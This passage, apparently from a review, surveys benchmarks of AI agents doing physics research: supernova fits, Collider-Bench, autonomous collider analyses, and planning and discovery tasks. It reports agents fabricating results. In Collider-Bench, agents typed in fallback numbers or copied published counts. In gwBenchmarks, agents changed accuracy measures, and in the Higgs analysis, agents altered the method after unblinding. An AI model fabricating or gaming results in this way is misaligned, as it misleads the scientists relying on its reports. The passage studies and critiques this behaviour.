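The other four tasks are closer to research. In the first, the agent receives a table of exploding stars, called type Ia supernovae, and has to estimate two numbers: the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant H₀, which is the universe's present rate of expansion. The supernovae all have nearly the same true brightness, so the fainter one looks, the farther away it is. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with larger numbers for fainter objects. A supernova with true magnitude M at a distance of d parsecs has the apparent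 magnitude

m = M + 5 log₁₀(d/10).

The distance itself has to come from the supernova's redshift, the stretching of its light. For a given redshift and share of dark energy, d is proportional to 1/H₀. The formula then becomes

m = M − 5 log₁₀ H₀ + (a part that depends only on redshift and dark energy).

If H₀ is 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec instead of 67, all the distances shrink by 8%, and every supernova should look brighter by 5 log₁₀(73/67), or 0.19 magnitudes. But if every supernova is also intrinsically 0.19 magnitudes fainter, the predicted measurements do not change. More supernovae alone therefore cannot determine H₀, and astronomers need a separate measurement of the absolute magnitude M, for example from supernovae in nearby galaxies whose distances they already know.

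The difference matters because two established methods give values of roughly 67 and 73 for the Hubble constant, and cosmologists have argued for years about why the values differ.

The share of dark energy doesn't have this problem, because it changes how brightness varies with redshift and not just the overall level. All four of the agent's completed runs got it right, averaging 0.722 against a published value of 0.72 ± 0.02. But in those runs the agent also reported a Hubble constant as though it had measured one. Rawat and Flek say that this number merely reflected the agent's starting assumption that every value between 50 and 90 was equally likely.

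Rawat and Flek are right that this was not a measurement, but their criticism of the agent is partly unfair. They say it added the Hubble constant (H₀) to the analysis without permission, but their own instructions told it to fit "two free parameters", H₀ and the share of dark energy. The agent's mistake was to follow those instructions without objecting.

Another possible cause is the table, which lists distances rather than apparent magnitudes. Astronomers calculated these distances by assuming a true brightness that corresponds to a Hubble constant of 70. An agent that fits them directly will get a value close to 70 with a small error bar. A result that only reflected the agent's starting assumption would also centre on 70, but with an error of about 11.5. The smaller error would be more misleading because it would make the result look like a precise measurement.

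The agent did worse on the other three tasks. When it estimated the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198, its five answers ranged from 10 billion to about 8 trillion times the mass of the Sun, and none was close to the published value of about 930 billion. In the task on the masses and sizes of planets, it got one of three key numbers consistently right. In the task on galaxies that bend light, four of five runs produced nothing, and the fifth was off by about 3%, which is four times the published uncertainty. The agent never warned that any of its results might be unreliable.

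These results are weak evidence of what current models can do, because Rawat and Flek published them in June 2026 but name only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A newer model might well notice that supernovae alone can't determine the Hubble constant, which is a textbook fact. The test is still useful because it checks whether an agent recognises that the data are insufficient to answer the question. Most reproduction tasks can't test this, since they ask questions that the published paper has already answered.

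### Does reproducing a result predict finding a new one?

UniPat AI argues that an AI system should reproduce known science before anyone trusts it to discover something new. Reproduction requires some of the same skills as discovery, because papers rarely describe every step and the agent has to work out missing details, such as where a simulation should start or when it has run long enough. Qiu, Deng and colleagues found that agents tended to fill such gaps with the most common choice instead of working out what suited the paper.

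But a paper also helps the agent a great deal, because it contains the question, the method and usually the answer, and shows that the project can succeed. An agent that can see the published number can keep changing its analysis until its result matches. ReplicationBench prevents this by hiding the values, but it still supplies the method.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this help. For the benchmark, 42 physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. The agent receives any data it needs and a short description like the one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It has to search the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement the physicist considers essential.

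In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 27%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 23%. Both got the correct numbers more often than they passed, in 46% and 39% of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra can do nearly all the research calculations in TheoPhysEval, but it fails most projects in which it has to decide what to calculate.

The physicists read all 168 attempts from an earlier round with GPT-6 Astra and found that nine of the failures were the graders' fault. The most common weakness, in 48% of the failed attempts, was a lack of rigour. Some agents tested their results with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the results, so the test could never fail. In 34%, the agent lacked the judgement of an experienced physicist. For example, some agents missed the main source of error in an experiment or kept adjusting the wrong part of a program. Few attempts failed because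 the agent didn't know the physics.

An agent with both weaknesses could still reproduce a published result, because the published value can reveal a wrong assumption and the paper's authors have usually identified the main source of error already. Success at reproduction is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do the research without the paper. Failure is more informative, because an agent that reverses a condition in its code without noticing would probably do the same in a new project, where it would have no published result to compare with.

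GPT-6 Astra passed 23% of the projects in FrontierPhysics but fully reproduced only 14% of the papers in PAPERBENCHX. These scores can't be used to tell whether research is easier than reproduction, or how closely the two abilities are related, because the benchmarks cover different fields and have different pass marks. A fair comparison would give the same agents the same projects twice, once with the published paper and once without. You et al. could do this for at least 18 of their tasks, since the research behind those has already been published.

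Even FrontierPhysics doesn't fully test discovery, because the physicists chose the questions and already knew the answers. Both kinds of benchmark also assume the original result is correct, as STARGAZER's tasks on real stars do. Researchers have given agents the same kind of test using collider searches for new particles, where most published searches have found none.

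## Can agents analyse data from particle colliders?

Agents have carried out complete analyses of recorded collider data, and most of their results agree with published ones. However, the error bars were wide and the agents ran each analysis only once, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Collider-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, repeats its tasks and scores the results against hidden answers, but its agents simulate collisions rather than analysing recorded ones.

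### From collisions to a claim

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons, and detectors such as CMS record the particles that fly out. The record of one collision is called an event. Before the analysis begins, software turns the detector's signals into a list of particles with energies and directions. Collider physicists therefore rarely start from strictly raw data, just as planet hunters usually start from a table of velocities.

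To search for a new particle, physicists select events that it could have produced. They might require an energetic photon and a momentum imbalance, which suggests that something invisible escaped. Known processes produce some similar events, called the background. Physicists estimate the background from simulations, or from recorded events in a "control region" where the new particle would hardly ever appear. They then compare the estimate with the number of selected events.

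Suppose physicists expect 100 background events and observe 120 events in total. The random scatter in the count is about √100 = 10, so the excess of 20 is 2 standard deviations. If the background estimate also has a systematic uncertainty of 10, the total uncertainty is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the same excess is only 1.4 standard deviations.

A physicist who can see the result while choosing which events to keep may unintentionally adjust the selection until an excess appears or the answer matches expectations. Collider teams therefore use blinding, which means hiding the events that determine the result while they develop the method on simulations and control regions. They look at the hidden events, or "unblind" them, only after fixing the method.

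### Simulated signals in Collider-Bench

*COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) has ten tasks based on four CMS searches for supersymmetry, a theory that predicts an undiscovered partner for every known particle. In one task, collisions produce pairs of gluinos, the hypothetical partners of the gluons that carry the strong force. Each gluino is about 1,900 times as heavy as a proton. The agent has to predict how many of these collisions would pass the CMS selection in each of four momentum ranges.

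The agent receives the CMS paper and public software that simulates the collision, the spray of particles that follows and, approximately, the detector's response. It has to code the selection the paper describes, run the simulation and submit the event counts within two and a half hours.

The agents in this benchmark therefore simulate events rather than analyse recorded ones. They do not estimate the background, and they never have to decide whether the data contain a signal. Even the reference answers are predictions of how many events a hypothetical particle would produce.

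The predicted number of events in a range is

L × σ × β × (selected simulated events in that range / all simulated events),

where L measures the amount of data, σ is the rate at which collisions produce the particles, and β is the share that decay in the relevant way. The last factor gives the shape of the distribution across the ranges. The other three affect only the total.

Suppose the reference counts in three ranges are 12, 6 and 2, and an agent predicts 24, 12 and 4 because it used twice the correct production rate. Both distributions have 60%, 30% and 10% of their events in the three ranges, so the shape is exactly right. But the total is 40 instead of 20. The benchmark's main measure of error is the relative L² distance,

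d = √[ Σ (ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σ yₖ² ],

where ŷₖ is the predicted count in range k and yₖ the reference count. The differences here are 12, 6 and 2, the same as the reference counts, so d = 1. An agent that submitted only zeros would get the same score.

To set a pass mark, a physicist worked through the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as an assistant. The largest error was 0.33, and an agent working alone passes if its error is smaller. If the shape is right, an agent can therefore pass with a total that is off by up to 33%.

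The table shows the number of tasks, out of ten, on which each model's average error was below 0.33, first for the event counts and then for the shape alone. Each model tried every task three times.

| Model | Event counts | Shape only | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7 | $10.71 | 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 7 | $14.21 | 40 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 5 | $7.63 | 66 minutes |
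| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 5 | $3.66 | 52 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0 | 4 | $0.89 | 102 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | $1.09 | 18 minutes |

No agent reliably matched even the physicist's worst result. The agents were much better at predicting the shape than the total number of events. On one search involving photons, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average shape error of 0.04 but a total error of 11.3, meaning it predicted roughly 12 times too many events. Agents sometimes calculated the production rate for the wrong process or particle mass, or calculated it correctly but did not apply it.

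Other failures began earlier in the analysis. In a search for partners of the top quark, GPT-5.5 had a shape error of 0.68 and a total error of 0.71, so correcting the production rate would hardly have reduced the total error. Its simulation or event selection was probably wrong.

The comparison with the physicist isn't quite fair. The physicist and the assistant could compare their counts with the reference values and look for the cause of any difference, while the agents working alone never saw those values. Faroughy and colleagues attribute the gap largely to scientific judgement, such as knowing which discrepancies matter, but a physicist without the reference values might also have missed a factor of two. Still, the two best agents used only about a quarter of the time allowed, so they had time for more checks of their own.

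In another test, Faroughy and colleagues removed the program that simulates the detector. GPT-5.5 found that the program was missing and wrote a simplified replacement. It did about as well as before on several tasks, but clearly worse on the four tasks from one of the photon searches, where the result depends more on details of the detector.

### Fabricated results

The agents could look up published collider results in a public database, and the only safeguard against copying the event counts was an instruction not to. Faroughy and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, examine the code, the output files and an extract from the log to determine where the submitted numbers came from.

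It checked 364 runs, which must include runs on a second version of the tasks that scores only the shape, since the main test had 180. It passed 87% of the runs, while 6% failed to produce a valid result and 6% contained fabricated numbers (percentages are rounded).

Some agents fabricated results by typing in a list of numbers as a fallback, or by drawing random values from a made-up curve instead of running the simulation. Others used the published counts after their own selection had rejected every event. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced most of the fabrications, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced almost none. The average errors exclude fabricated runs, which may make the models that fabricate most look more accurate than they are.

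Passing the check means only that the numbers came from a real computation. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that its simulated detector was treating an invisible particle as visible. It fixed the mistake, but the new simulation didn't finish in time, so the submitted counts came from the faulty one, and the run still passed. The checking model can also miss fabrications, because it sees at most 50,000 characters of each log. Rerunning the agent's code and scoring only the new output would be a stronger test.

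### An autonomous analysis of recorded collisions

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had agents analyse data from real collisions. Five of the six analyses in the June version use archived data from ALEPH, a detector at LEP, CERN's earlier electron-positron collider. The sixth uses CMS data from 2012.

Their framework, Just Furnish Context, gives the agents general instructions on how collider physicists work, but no ready-made analysis. All the agents run on Claude Opus 4.8. One agent plans the work and passes it to others, which choose the selection criteria, estimate the background and systematic uncertainties, and write a report. For the ALEPH data, the agents can also search hundreds of the experiment's old papers.

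Other agents review each stage. One sees only the task and the results, like an outside referee. Another compares the work with the field's conventions and similar published analyses. A program checks for impossible values, such as a negative number of events. An "arbiter" agent then decides whether to continue, but cannot overrule the program's most serious warnings.

The agents develop the method on simulated data and then try it on a random 10% of the hidden events. The software then stops and gives a physicist a draft report and a checklist. The physicist can approve the full unblinding, request changes or end the analysis. Until then, the blinding relies on an instruction telling the agents not to look at the hidden events. This is a weak safeguard, because Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context.

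Each analysis took about ten hours, including waits for usage limits to reset. Four of the analyses produced nine values that Moreno and colleagues could compare with published ones.

| Quantity | Published value | Agents' value | Difference in standard deviations | Agents' error bar / published error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
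| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to quarks (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Share of those decays that produce b quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of b quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
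| Weak mixing parameter | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs decays to tau particles, relative to theory | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

Eight of the nine values are within two standard deviations of the published ones. The exception is the width of the Z boson, a short-lived particle that carries the weak force. Collisions produce the most Z bosons at one energy and fewer at higher or lower energies, and the width describes how broad this peak is. When the agents selected events, they lost a different share away from the peak than at its centre. They didn't fully correct for this, so the peak looked too narrow.

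### How much does the agreement mean?

The difference in standard deviations is

(agents' value − published value) / √(agents' error² + published error²),

so a larger error bar makes any difference look smaller. The agents' Z mass is off by 0.025 GeV, eight times the published error bar, but counts as good agreement because their own error bar is so wide. Of the eight values from ALEPH data, the Z width has the smallest error bar relative to the published one, and it is the value that disagrees.

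Wide error bars are reasonable here, because the public data lack some of the calibrations that the original teams used and can't support a more precise claim. But they also allow a fairly inaccurate value to pass the test, so passing is weak evidence of an agent's skill. The nine values also come from only four analyses, so an error in one analysis can affect several values.

Most of the correct answers were also known in advance. The agents could read ALEPH's papers, and Claude had probably seen values such as the mass of the Z boson in training. Blinding hides the data but not the expected answer, so an agent can still stop looking for mistakes once its result looks right. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a case study with simulated collisions, acknowledges the same weakness. Its agent first reproduced a published result, but there was no technical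 barrier to looking that result up.

### A Higgs result that changed after unblinding

The CMS analysis measured how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. The result is a signal strength μ, which is 1 if the decays are as common as theory predicts and 0 if there are none.

When the agents first unblinded the data, they got μ = 0.34 ± 1.20. One important background comes from top quarks, and the agents had assumed that its simulated size was right to within 35%. They had already measured this background in a control region but had not used that measurement in the final fit. Once they included it, the estimated top-quark background fell to 65% of the simulated amount, and μ rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

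The second background estimate is better because it comes from recorded events and not from a guess. The agents could have made the same change before unblinding without objection. But they changed the method after seeing the result, which blinding is supposed to prevent. If the first value had been close to 1, they might never have looked for a problem.

Moreno and colleagues say the agent found and corrected the mistake on its own, though their timing records also include human review and revision after unblinding.

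Neither value provides much information about the Higgs boson. The final result is only about 1.15 standard deviations above zero, so the data are compatible both with the predicted number of decays and with none.

The agents also rebuilt the fit in separate statistical software and got the same answer. This shows that they calculated the fit correctly, but both versions use the same background estimates, so any mistake in those estimates would affect both. The check was still worth making because an earlier test of how well the fit described the data had an error that made every fit look almost perfect. The correct test gave a probability of 6.5%, which is acceptable but not impressive.

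The agents also had more help than the phrase "short prompt" suggests. Moreno and colleagues say the prompts specified only the goal and where to find the data, but the Higgs prompt also told the agents which group of events to analyse separately, how to estimate another background from recorded data and how large to make one of the main uncertainties. A physicist who knew the dataset's problems had evidently already made some of the difficult decisions.

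Moreno and colleagues repeated the Higgs analysis once with each of two other models. GPT-5.5 got a value near or somewhat above 1, and Claude Fable 5 got a negative value, though within about one standard deviation of 1. All three models used the same data, so the differences come from choices made during the analysis. One run per model is too few to tell whether the models differ systematically or whether the same model would vary just as much from run to run.

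### A measurement without a published answer

One of the ALEPH analyses has no published result to compare with. When a Z boson decays into a quark and an antiquark, each produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles. The quark emits other particles, and the jet branches repeatedly. Physicists can reconstruct these branchings and plot each one by its angle and sideways momentum on a map called the Lund plane. Experiments at the LHC have measured the Lund plane in proton collisions, but apparently nobody had published a measurement for collisions between electrons and positrons.

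The agents used about 1.3 million events from 1994, split each one in half, and found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 main branchings per half. Almost all of the uncertainty is systematic, since the statistical part is only 0.0014.

The agents corrected for the detector using a single old simulation, the only one available with a full model of ALEPH. Their result is 1.3% below that simulation's prediction but 9% to 18% above the predictions of four modern simulations. This could mean the correction pulled the result towards the old simulation, so the agents rebuilt the correction using the modern predictions. The result changed by less than 0.7%. But every version used the same detector model, so an error in that model would have affected them all.

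The reviewing agents also caught a serious overstatement. According to the first draft, the data ruled out the modern simulations "at high significance", but the analysis treated related systematic uncertainties too simply. The final version does not include the claim.

Moreno and colleagues call the result a candidate measurement and ask other physicists to check it. They believe it is the first new measurement in particle physics that an AI agent has produced autonomously. But physicists chose the quantity to measure, and the prompt included the name of the algorithm for reconstructing the branchings and a note that the measurement would be the first of its kind.

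Moreno and colleagues found that, across all the analyses, agents often identified a problem correctly and described it in the report but didn't fix it. Fixing some of these problems would have required another analysis of similar size. A report like this isn't a finished measurement, but it is still useful to an expert, who can see what remains to be done.

### Supervision at every step

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) used ALEPH data from the same year but supervised the agents throughout. Claude and OpenAI's Codex wrote all the code, while physicists approved the selection, the correction for detector effects, the treatment of uncertainties and the final figures.

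The agents measured thrust, which describes how closely the particles in an event line up along one axis:

T = max over n of [ Σ |pᵢ · n| / Σ |pᵢ| ].

Here pᵢ is the momentum of particle i and n is a unit vector. T is 1 if all the particles fly out along a single line and 1/2 if they spread evenly in all directions.

The correction matters a great deal because the detector blurs this quantity enough to move about two thirds of simulated events into a different range. The final distribution agrees well with ALEPH's published result from 2004, except near T = 1.

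This agreement is also limited evidence, because the physicists gave the agents the 2004 paper, older analysis code and internal notes. But while supervising the agents, the physicists caught problems that a check of the final curve might have missed. For example, they noticed too many particles in one direction and traced the excess to a particular part of the detector. They also found that they had often assumed the agents would know what counted as an acceptable correction or a sensible set of ranges, and had to explain it over several rounds.

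Badea and colleagues used human judgement throughout the analysis, while Moreno and colleagues used it mainly at the unblinding step. The two studies measured different quantities and didn't run the same task with both levels of supervision, so they can't show how much the extra supervision improves a result.

### Looking for a hidden particle

The LHC Olympics test whether an analyst can find a signal without knowing what it looks like, which neither reproduction nor a standard measurement tests. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes how participants developed methods on a practice dataset and then tried them on "black boxes" of simulated collisions. Each black box contained either an unknown anomaly or none, so a method that always found something would make a false claim on any box without an anomaly.

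In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2025) gave this dataset to teams of agents based on four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The agents wrote code, ran standard tools and built on their earlier attempts. Moreno and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of the best human-designed methods.

Some agents combined two established techniques without being told to. One is to look for a bump in the mass distribution, since a new particle produces extra events near its own mass. The other is to train a classifier to distinguish events in a narrow mass range from events just outside it. If the data contain only background, the two groups should look nearly the same, so a clear difference suggests a signal.

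This is good evidence that agents can choose a sensible method, but not that they can invent one. The dataset is public and physicists have studied it heavily, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of these techniques, or even of the hidden signals.

*Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a newer version of the task. Agents give every event an anomaly score, and the grader rewards them for picking out the signal but penalises "sculpting", in which the selection creates a bump in the mass distribution. For example, if three neighbouring mass ranges contain 1,000, 800 and 640 background events, a selection that keeps 1%, 2% and 1% of them leaves about 10, 16 and 6. The middle range then has a peak that looks like a new particle, even though all the events are background.

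Scores for eight models ranged from 0.203 to 0.911. In the best run, the agent tested its method on samples with a weak signal and on samples with no signal. The second test can reveal a false bump before the agent reports a discovery. The task still supplies a simulated background to train on, and the agents know they are looking for a bump in events with two jets. Physicists searching real data have no perfect simulation and don't know whether there is a signal to find.

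### Model, software or luck?

The reason an agent does well is often unclear. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of the harness, the software around a model that manages its instructions, tools and records. In September 2026, the paper listed 31 agent systems for particle physics and related fields, but only four relevant benchmarks. Of those four, only Collider-Bench was designed around reproducing LHC analyses.

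Most of these systems have their own model, instructions and tools, so when one does better than another, researchers can't tell which part made the difference. Collider-Bench has the same problem because it runs GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

Reported success rates can also measure different things. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) gives a success rate of over 90% for Dr. Sai, a system of agents at the BESIII collider experiment in Beijing, in carrying out analyses requested in ordinary language. An agent can complete every step of an analysis and still get the wrong answer, as many agents in Collider-Bench did.

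Menzo and colleagues propose changing one part at a time and repeating each test. For the Higgs analysis, researchers could run Claude Opus 4.8 twenty times with the same instructions, then change only the model. The spread of the first twenty results would show how much the answer depends on chance, and the worst runs would show how badly an analysis can go wrong. Menzo and colleagues also want researchers to keep complete records, including any human intervention, so that others can regrade a run without repeating it.

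Particle physicists have since begun to build more controlled tests. *HEPTABench* (2026) is a framework for evaluations that researchers can transfer between agent systems, and *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analyses of experimental data in "sealed worlds".

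## Which parts of research do the benchmarks leave untested?

Together, existing benchmarks test nearly every step of research in physics and astronomy, but each usually covers only one or two steps, mostly in simulations. The steps are choosing a question, planning observations, operating instruments, calibrating them, selecting data, fitting, estimating systematic uncertainties, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next. Many benchmarks test fitting, but almost none test choosing a question, and hardly any involve a real instrument.

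### Planning space missions

AstroReason-Bench, from January 2026, tests whether agents can plan the work of satellites. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version under its new name. That version has seven kinds of task, with five test cases each. An agent has two hours to write a plan, and a separate program then recalculates the orbits, camera angles and resources. A plan that breaks any rule scores zero. The table compares the best of five agents with specialised planning programs, and higher scores are better.

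| Task | Best agent's model | Agent | Specialised programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling photographs of the Earth | GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Choosing photographs for the SPOT-5 satellite | GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Sharing antenna time among spacecraft | GPT-5.4 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Photographing targets in stereo | GPT-5.4 | 68.9 | 96.1 |
| Covering a region | Kimi K2.6 | 73.2 | 86.4 |
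| Designing satellite orbits for frequent repeat visits | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Adding satellites to relay messages | GPT-5.4 | 64.9 | 61.8 |

The agents did worst, relative to the specialised programs, on tasks with complicated geometry. A stereo image needs two overlapping photographs taken from suitably different angles. Kimi K2.6 submitted valid plans in all five stereo cases but scored only 0.25, because its photographs rarely formed usable pairs.

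Agents could check their plans while working, and this made a large difference. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an orbit program that was slightly off, then corrected it after the checker returned a camera angle of 30.041°, above the 30° limit. But Claude never ran the checker on the regional tasks, where it averaged only 21.2.

The comparison with specialised programs is rough because each task has only five cases and the programs' plans may not be the best possible. Wang and colleagues also admit that their instructions were ambiguous about the sign of one camera angle, which caused some of the stereo failures.

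The benchmark tests only part of scientific planning, because each case already specifies the goals and how much each one counts. An astronomer planning new observations of GJ 581 would have to work out which nights would best separate a planet's signal from the effects of the star's rotation. Gravity-Bench comes closer to testing this, but its data contain no noise.

### Paying for simulations

Observations and simulations take time and money, but most benchmarks don't account for either. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has models choose settings for simulations of fluids, solids and plasmas. For 11 of the 12 simulators, it measures the computation used by counting arithmetic operations, so the result does not depend on which computer runs the simulation.

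The model chooses one setting at a time, such as the spacing of the grid used to calculate a flow. Halving the spacing in two dimensions gives four times as many points and often requires twice as many time steps, in which case the simulation takes eight times as much computation. If the grid is too coarse, the result is less accurate than required.

For successful attempts, the efficiency is

reference cost / model's cost.

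Efficiency is measured against a systematic scan of the settings. The reference is the compute needed for the least demanding adequate setting the scan found if the model has only one attempt, or for the entire scan if it has up to ten. In the second case, a model that uses twice as much compute as the scan before it succeeds has an efficiency of 0.5.

GPT-5 did best, choosing an adequate setting on 62% of first attempts and within ten attempts on 81% of tasks. With ten attempts, the five models succeeded on 66% to 81% of tasks, but their attempts typically cost 1.5 to 2.7 times as much money as running the scan.

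A current agent could run the scan itself. Cao and colleagues recommend this but did not allow it in the main test. They also tried letting models choose the starting point for a search program. Success rose by 8.6%, but the computation required doubled because the models chose needlessly fine settings. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at judging how much computation is needed.

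### Discovering altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can discover a law from their own experiments. A model could recall a real law, such as the law of gravity, from training, so the benchmark uses 108 altered versions of 12 well-known laws. Each altered version appears in three experimental settings, which gives 324 tasks.

Suppose gravity followed

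F = Cm₁m₂/r³

instead of falling with the square of the distance. The agent chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulation returns the force. Doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth, where the real law gives a quarter, so a few well-chosen experiments reveal the exponent. The constant C has different units from Newton's constant, which keeps the equation consistent.

In the harder settings, the law is one part of a larger system. The agent has the system's other equations but receives only the final output, so it has to work backwards from that output to the law. The grader checks the form of the law but not the value of the constant.

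GPT-5 found 90% of the easiest laws when it could measure them directly, but only 40% of the hardest laws in the most complex systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 97% to 17%.

These scores come from exact measurements. When Zheng and colleagues added noise to GPT-5-mini's measurements, even the smallest amount lowered accuracy by 12% to 16%. As the noise increased, the agent found fewer correct laws, but its formulas predicted the data almost as well as before. STARGAZER's agents also fitted a star's velocities well with the wrong planets.

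Being able to run code helped weak models but hurt some stronger ones. GPT-4.1 rose from 6% to 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 51% to 41%. GPT-5 lost less than three points, which could be chance. Zheng and colleagues suspect that stronger models use code to refine the first formula that fits reasonably well instead of looking for others. Gemini used fewer phrases such as "what if" once it had code, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

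In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in a newer small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25% of 243 runs on NewtonBench, the agent made claims that its own data didn't support. In 16%, it identified conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. Software that recorded every hypothesis with the evidence for and against it reduced these rates to 20% and 10%, and raised the model's score from 47% to 61%.

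NewtonBench gives the agent the relevant quantities, whereas a researcher may not know which ones matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) presents stranger simulated worlds, some with hidden kinds of particles or extra dimensions. Yu and colleagues report that Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 6% of single attempts on these worlds, or 15% with their software.

### SciCode and its correction

SciCode, from 2024, tests whether models can turn theory into working numerical programs. Its 80 problems come from research in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each has several steps, and a model solves a problem only if every step passes. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right would solve about 59% of five-step problems.

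By mid-2026, the best models seemed stuck at solving about 60% of the steps, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored no higher than GPT-5.5. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that this plateau was mostly due to defects in the benchmark. It reports 263 defects in the 65 test problems, including 192 that could cause the grader to reject a correct program.

One problem requires a QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as the product of two simpler matrices, Q and R. Reversing the signs of Q's last column and R's last diagonal entry leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are correct. The grader accepted only one, and the problem didn't specify which. Another problem's reference answer reflected one program's rounding errors, which a different correct program would not reproduce.

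Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer and repaired the rest. The table shows results before and after the repairs for five of the 12 models they tested.

| Model | Steps solved | Whole problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 58.2% → 98.3% | 23.4% → 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% → 95.1% | 20.3% → 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% → 89.5% | 23.4% → 81.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% → 89.2% | 21.9% → 76.6% |
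| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% → 84.3% | 15.6% → 70.3% |

The result closely resembles that of the audit of physics questions by Ansari and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also looked for tests that were too lenient and tightened eight of them, a check that was not part of the physics audit. Most scores come from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

The high scores depend partly on help that a researcher wouldn't have. For each step, the model receives background written by an expert, including the relevant theory. Without it, GPT-5.5 solved 66% of the problems instead of 91%. In one problem, three models replaced an unusual equation in the instructions with the standard textbook version, but they used the unusual one when the background repeated it.

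### Gravitational waves, materials and surveys

*gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) contains eight tasks in gravitational-wave astronomy, but none requires an agent to find a wave in a detector's recordings. The agents build tools for such work, for example a fast approximation of the waves from two merging black holes. The best approximation's error, measured against the full simulations, was about 30 times the target. Two of the 15 agents failed basic integrity checks. Some agents tested their tools on only part of the data or changed the measure of accuracy, so Islam and colleagues calculated new scores instead of using the agents' own.

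*Large Language Models for Limited Noisy Data* (2025) does use real recordings from the LIGO detectors. A language model fine-tuned on only 90 events correctly classified 97.4% of the segments with a gravitational wave and the same share of those without. This would not be accurate enough for a search on its own, because most recordings contain no detectable wave. If one segment in 10,000 had a wave, the model would raise about 260 false alarms for each real one. The study tests a specially trained classifier, not a general model or an agent.

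In condensed matter physics, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026), in *CME-SpectrumBench*, used 190 questions about simulated measurements of materials. Many imitate an experiment in which light knocks electrons out of a material and a detector records their energy and momentum. The model receives the resulting image as a table of intensities and might have to trace how energy varies with momentum. Each numerical answer x earns

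γ² / [(x − x₀)² + γ²],

where x₀ is the true value and γ a typical experimental error. For energies, γ is 0.003 electronvolts, so an answer that is off by that amount scores 0.5, and one that is off by twice as much scores 0.2.

The best model averaged 0.34 when it read the tables directly and 0.46 when it could write code. A program that a graduate student wrote in three days scored 0.45. Code helped much less when the noise or blurring was severe.

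Laboratory tests mostly replace the equipment with software. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes Q-DevBench, in which agents operate virtual instruments and must take the measurements themselves because they cannot open the data files directly. Other researchers have had models design instruments in simulations. *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026) covers the layers of a calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles by absorbing them. *NeutronGym* (2026) covers neutron instruments, and its makers found nine faults in their own scoring and task generation.

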